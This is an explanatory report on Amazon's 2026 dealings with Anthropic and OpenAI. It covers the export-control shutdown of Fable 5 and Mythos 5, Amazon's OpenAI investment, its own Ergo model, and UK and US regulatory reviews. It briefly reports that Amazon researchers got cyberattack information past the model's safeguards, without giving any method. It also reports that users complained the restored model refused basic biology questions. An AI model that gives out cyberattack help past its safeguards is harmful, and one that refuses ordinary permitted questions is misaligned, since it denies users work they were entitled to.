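### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

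In June 2026, Amazon questioned the safety of a Claude model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June, with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Within days, Amazon researchers had obtained information from the model about how to carry out a cyberattack. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (Constantin, 2026), Jassy told the Treasury Secretary about this.

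On 12 June the government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone.

Jassy's warning may not have been the only cause of the order. The source quoted in Texas Guardian's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models* described him as one of several technology leaders who had discussed the risks with senior officials that week. Amazon did not immediately comment. It also isn't obvious that Amazon stood to gain. Its own models compete with Claude, but it also sold Fable 5 and held a very large stake in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

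In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had given it no written details of the concern, that the results it had seen were minor, and that other companies' models could produce them too. Government bodies, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal way to defeat them. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It still supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

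Anthropic said that perfect protection against misuse was probably impossible for any company, but that its safeguards for Fable 5 made misuse difficult and allowed it to catch attackers quickly. That is a reasonable standard, but as a sales pitch it is less reassuring than "Safety built in".

The same statement shows that safety measures can hurt sales. Anthropic wrote that many users had found the safeguards too broad. It had also begun keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate attacks, and admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". Amazon later promised that Anthropic cannot see what customers write in their own data centres, which should appeal to those who disliked the 30-day rule. It is unclear how Anthropic would watch for misuse there.

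On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations, and on 30 June, after a Commerce Department review, it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). By then Anthropic had added guardrails that block some cybersecurity questions and pass them to a less capable model. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to AWS soon afterwards. Some users then complained that it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The company discloses that one of its writers, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

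No comment from Garman on the shutdown has come to light, although it took a leading product away from AWS customers for about three weeks. The episode could lend some support to his November argument, since Amazon's own researchers had shown that a model's built-in safeguards can fail. But the controls he recommends, Guardrails and Greenlight, would not have helped. They protect a business from its own agents, and the business writes the rules, so a customer who wants to attack somebody else will not write a rule against it. To prevent such attacks, AWS depends heavily on the safeguards that Anthropic builds into Claude.

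## Can Amazon back Anthropic's rivals and still be a fair partner?

Amazon can probably treat Anthropic fairly while also backing OpenAI, because it makes money when either company does well. Garman has promised AWS's partners fair treatment. But he does not appear to have said who checks that Amazon keeps the promise, and little in the public record would hold Amazon to it if its interests changed.

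### From "always open" to $50 billion

Garman was willing to sell OpenAI's models long before he could. In December 2024 he rejected the idea that one model is best and said AWS was "always open" to offering OpenAI's. Big Technology's *AWS CEO Matt Garman Talks Amazon’s Big Bets in AI Chips, Reasoning* mentioned this willingness in the introduction to its interview with him. He risked little by saying so, because Microsoft then had the exclusive right to offer those models through its cloud.

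By April 2026 Amazon had far more at stake. Digital Today, a Korean news site, put Amazon's investment in OpenAI at $50 billion. That figure doesn't separate money paid from money promised, and the difference between the two can be large. By the end of June, for example, Amazon had paid a little over half of what it may invest in Anthropic.

OpenAI has also signed computing deals with AWS worth up to $100 billion, according to Platformer. Anthropic has committed to at least $110 billion. If Amazon invests the full $50 billion in OpenAI, its investment will equal at least half of what OpenAI spends under those deals, compared with at most 30 percent for Anthropic. The charge that Amazon is paying for its own sales is therefore stronger in OpenAI's case.

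Garman told the journalist Alex Heath that Amazon's partnership with OpenAI had been in the works for "the last six to nine months", which suggests that it began between July and October 2025, while Anthropic was moving into the Indiana campus. According to Heath (2026), in *How Amazon got OpenAI back*, Amazon was OpenAI's first cloud partner when OpenAI was still a small research lab, but lost that position to Microsoft. Garman's pitch for winning it back was "I think we'll be a better partner to OpenAI".

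AWS could sell OpenAI's models only after Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights. On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI could offer its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and will normally get new products first. The next day, AWS put GPT-5.4 on Bedrock as a preview. It also announced Bedrock Managed Agents, a service built with OpenAI that gives agents the memory, permissions and activity logs that companies would otherwise have to set up themselves.

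Amazon's deal with OpenAI took away an advantage Anthropic had. Many large companies want to use AI models on the cloud where they already keep their data, and the newsletter Stratechery had argued for some time that Claude's presence on several clouds helped Anthropic for that reason. An AWS customer can now choose GPT without leaving AWS. Anthropic has no obvious right to complain, since losing an advantage to a competitor isn't in itself unfair treatment.

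On 1 December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Garman on stage at re:Invent to announce joint work on cybersecurity (Mzekandaba, 2026). OpenAI (2026) said the same day that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's. That growth is less impressive because OpenAI started from nothing there, while Claude already had more than 100,000 customers.

### Garman's defence at HumanX

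Garman gave his main defence at the HumanX conference in San Francisco in April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's models reached Bedrock. Digital Today, citing a TechCrunch report of 8 April, reports that he began with AWS's history. AWS could not develop every service itself, so it worked with outside companies and competed with some of them from the beginning. Garman called this "the way AWS has done business for a long time".

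He said that AWS had learned to manage such conflicts and had promised its partners not to give itself an "unfair competitive advantage". He added that customers want every leading model and that AWS's rivals already sold both Claude and GPT.

Garman's point about rivals was true of Microsoft but not of Google. Until late April, according to Fortune (2026), customers could get OpenAI's GPT models only through Microsoft's cloud, which also sold Claude. Google sold Claude but not GPT. Still, AWS had good reason to want both, since one large rival already had them.

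But this explains only why AWS would sell the two companies' models, not why Amazon needed to own part of each. Microsoft has also backed both, so Amazon's position is not unusual, but that doesn't make it fair.

Garman's claims about what customers want are better supported. Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's sales partnerships, said in October 2026 that Bedrock offered more than a hundred models and that customers chose among them based on whether they cared most about speed, cost or a particular kind of work (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). A cloud company that pushed one model on every customer would lose some of them.

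In a joint interview with Altman for Stratechery, Garman said AWS counts it as a win when a partner succeeds on its platform, whereas some other companies feel they have to own everything. Asked whether AWS had ended up neutral by design or by luck, he said, "A little bit on purpose."

### Why an AI lab is not like a database

Garman told Stratechery that AWS had taken the same approach to databases, where it sells its own products alongside other companies'. This is a reasonable precedent for selling models, but a weaker one for supplying the companies that make them.

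A Trainium chip running GPT cannot run Claude at the same time, whereas AWS can sell another copy of a partner's database without taking one away from anyone else. Garman said that OpenAI's models on Bedrock would use a mix of Trainium and GPUs, with more of the work moving to Trainium over time. Anthropic and OpenAI will therefore increasingly draw on the same supply. Altman said in the same interview that far more customers were asking for extra capacity at any price than were arguing about price. While that shortage lasts, AWS has to decide who gets the next chips, and a delay of a few months could hold back a lab's next model.

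Long contracts settle part of this in advance. Garman told Platformer that customers often commit to using capacity for three or five years, and Anthropic's agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts. But a contract for a total amount may still leave AWS some freedom to decide which sites open first and where to send its best engineers when something breaks.

A database company can usually write its software elsewhere and use AWS only to sell it, but Anthropic also uses AWS to make Claude. Garman acknowledged that AWS offers less choice in basic infrastructure, where it relies heavily on its own products. "We have one S3," he said of its storage service. So his case for neutrality is weakest for the part of AWS that Anthropic depends on most.

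Bedrock Managed Agents was a small test of that neutrality. When Stratechery asked whether AWS would offer something similar for other companies' models, Garman said it was focused on OpenAI for now and that "the fullness of time is a long time." Amazon announced Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock seven months later, on 2 December 2026. Until then, Claude customers could build agents with AgentCore, AWS's set of separate components, but they had to do more of the work themselves.

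This gave OpenAI a head start, but it is weak evidence of favouritism. OpenAI had helped build its version, which was still in preview in December. Anthropic was also selling its full set of tools through AWS, so it may have been in no hurry to add another product.

### Amazon's own models

Amazon also competes with Anthropic directly. It had a model family called Titan before it launched Nova in December 2024, and two years later it added Ergo, which is closer to Claude's main business. Ergo is an open-weight model, which customers can download and modify. It has 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and Amazon designed it for software engineering and agents, according to Herrera's *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (2026).

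Ergo is probably not much of a threat to Claude yet. Amazon says it ranks first or second on several benchmarks and runs twice as fast as comparable models, but the company mainly wants it to compete with popular Chinese open-weight models. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". He also said Amazon often makes its own versions of services it offers customers, a habit that would worry a partner.

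Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it some reason to limit its support for Anthropic's rivals. The investment site INDmoney estimated Amazon's economic exposure at 19.7 percent of Anthropic's value in June 2026. On that rough estimate, Amazon loses about 20 cents for every dollar Anthropic's value falls. But it keeps all the profit from its own models, so it could still gain when a customer switches from Claude to Ergo.

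Amazon's stake in Anthropic matters more in the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion in September 2026, nearly five times the total it has agreed to invest in OpenAI. If Amazon favoured the company in which it had more money at stake, OpenAI would have more reason to worry than Anthropic.

Favouritism could also be hard to detect. Garman told Platformer that Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, chooses a model for each task and uses cheaper ones where they are good enough. This saves customers money but lets Amazon decide which company gets the work. If Kiro began sending more tasks to Ergo, outsiders would struggle to tell whether Ergo was the best value or was favoured because it belongs to Amazon.

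### What would enforce the promise?

Anthropic's clearest protection is that Amazon cannot outvote its management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The strategic partners' shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could not use them to build up its own voting power.

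These rules limit what Amazon can do as a shareholder, but not what it can do as a supplier, a seller or a large company with access to government, as Jassy's June 2026 warning to officials about Fable 5 showed.

The contracts give Amazon a financial reason to deliver. Anthropic pays only as capacity arrives, so Amazon would lose revenue by holding back chips it had promised. That reason is weaker when another customer is waiting for the same chips and will pay as much for them. A guarantee of equal treatment would help, but neither Garman nor Amazon is known to have described one.

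Information is harder to control than votes. Amazon's chip designers use what they learn from Anthropic to improve Trainium for everyone, including OpenAI. AWS could keep Claude's design secret from OpenAI, but it would be unfair to OpenAI to reserve a better chip or a software fix for Anthropic alone. Anthropic may benefit from OpenAI's work on Trainium in the same way.

AWS also learns a good deal from selling models. Garman told Platformer that it has "an enormous amount of data" about what its customers are doing and what they plan to buy. He was explaining how Amazon decides what to build, but Amazon's model developers could use the same data to see where Claude sells well. An information barrier would prevent this. Garman told Stratechery that customers' data stays inside their own protected part of AWS, which addresses a separate concern about what OpenAI can see.

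Garman could not enforce such a barrier across Amazon by himself. The chip designers no longer report to him, so he would need Jassy's support for any promise that covers them.

### What regulators found

In 2024, when Amazon's investment was still $4 billion, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether the partnership gave Amazon "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can count as a merger under UK law. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes several facts that pointed away from control. Amazon's notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and neither the computing agreement nor the agreement to sell Claude was exclusive.

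Other facts suggested that Amazon had influence over Anthropic. Amazon had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues and to raise concerns with them. At the companies' request, the published decision doesn't name those issues. The CMA also said that supplying computing power can create material influence if the AI developer comes to depend on the supplier. Amazon has consistently denied having such influence.

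The CMA never settled the question, because it decided on 27 September 2024 that the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied 25 percent or more. Amazon's spokesperson welcomed the CMA's "lack of jurisdiction" and argued that the investment increased competition by helping a new company enter the market. The spokesperson's description of the decision was more exact than the title of Computing's article, *CMA clears Amazon’s £3bn investment into AI start-up Anthropic*, which could suggest that the CMA had found the deal harmless.

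In November 2024 the CMA decided that Google's partnership with Anthropic did not qualify for investigation either (*Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry*, 2024).

Anthropic would probably pass the turnover test now. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate, it would need to earn only about 0.2 percent of its revenue in the UK to pass the threshold, which rose from £70 million to £100 million in January 2025. But the CMA has only four months after a deal is completed, or after the important facts become public, to refer it for a full investigation, so it would probably need a new transaction to review.

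The US Federal Trade Commission also examined Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, in a January 2025 staff study of AI partnerships that was not a legal ruling on the deals. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. Both concerns apply to Garman's promise. Neither regulator is known to have acted against the partnership since.

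### Anthropic's other partners

Anthropic has protected itself by working with Amazon's rivals, just as Amazon works with Anthropic's. Its May 2026 funding statement, published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026), lists 5 gigawatts of capacity using Google's chips, equal to the maximum from Amazon, as well as GPUs from SpaceX. The statement describes Claude as the first leading model available on the three largest clouds.

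Microsoft and Nvidia joined Anthropic's investors in November 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists promised investments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia, along with Anthropic's commitment to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic received part of the two companies' investment in its February 2026 funding round.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. The $110 billion minimum for AWS is about 14 percent of that, so Anthropic is much less dependent on Amazon than the word "primary" suggests. If AWS treated it badly, Anthropic could place its next large order elsewhere, and that threat probably protects it better than Garman's promise does.

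It would work slowly, however. Anthropic already uses more than a million Trainium2 chips, and no other supplier is likely to have that much spare capacity during a shortage. Anthropic's engineers would also need time to move work tuned for Trainium. Anthropic also owes AWS minimum payments, so it can get additional capacity from other suppliers far more easily than it can leave AWS.

Anthropic has spread its risk among several large partners, but the others have conflicts of interest much like Amazon's. Google makes its own Gemini models, Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Nvidia sells the chips that Trainium is meant to replace.

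Garman seems relaxed about these arrangements. He told Stratechery matter-of-factly that people who talk to Claude may be using GPUs, Trainium or Google's TPUs without knowing which. This fits his view that partners should be free to work with competitors. That view also suits AWS, which would find it hard to object to Anthropic's deal with Google while selling OpenAI's models itself.
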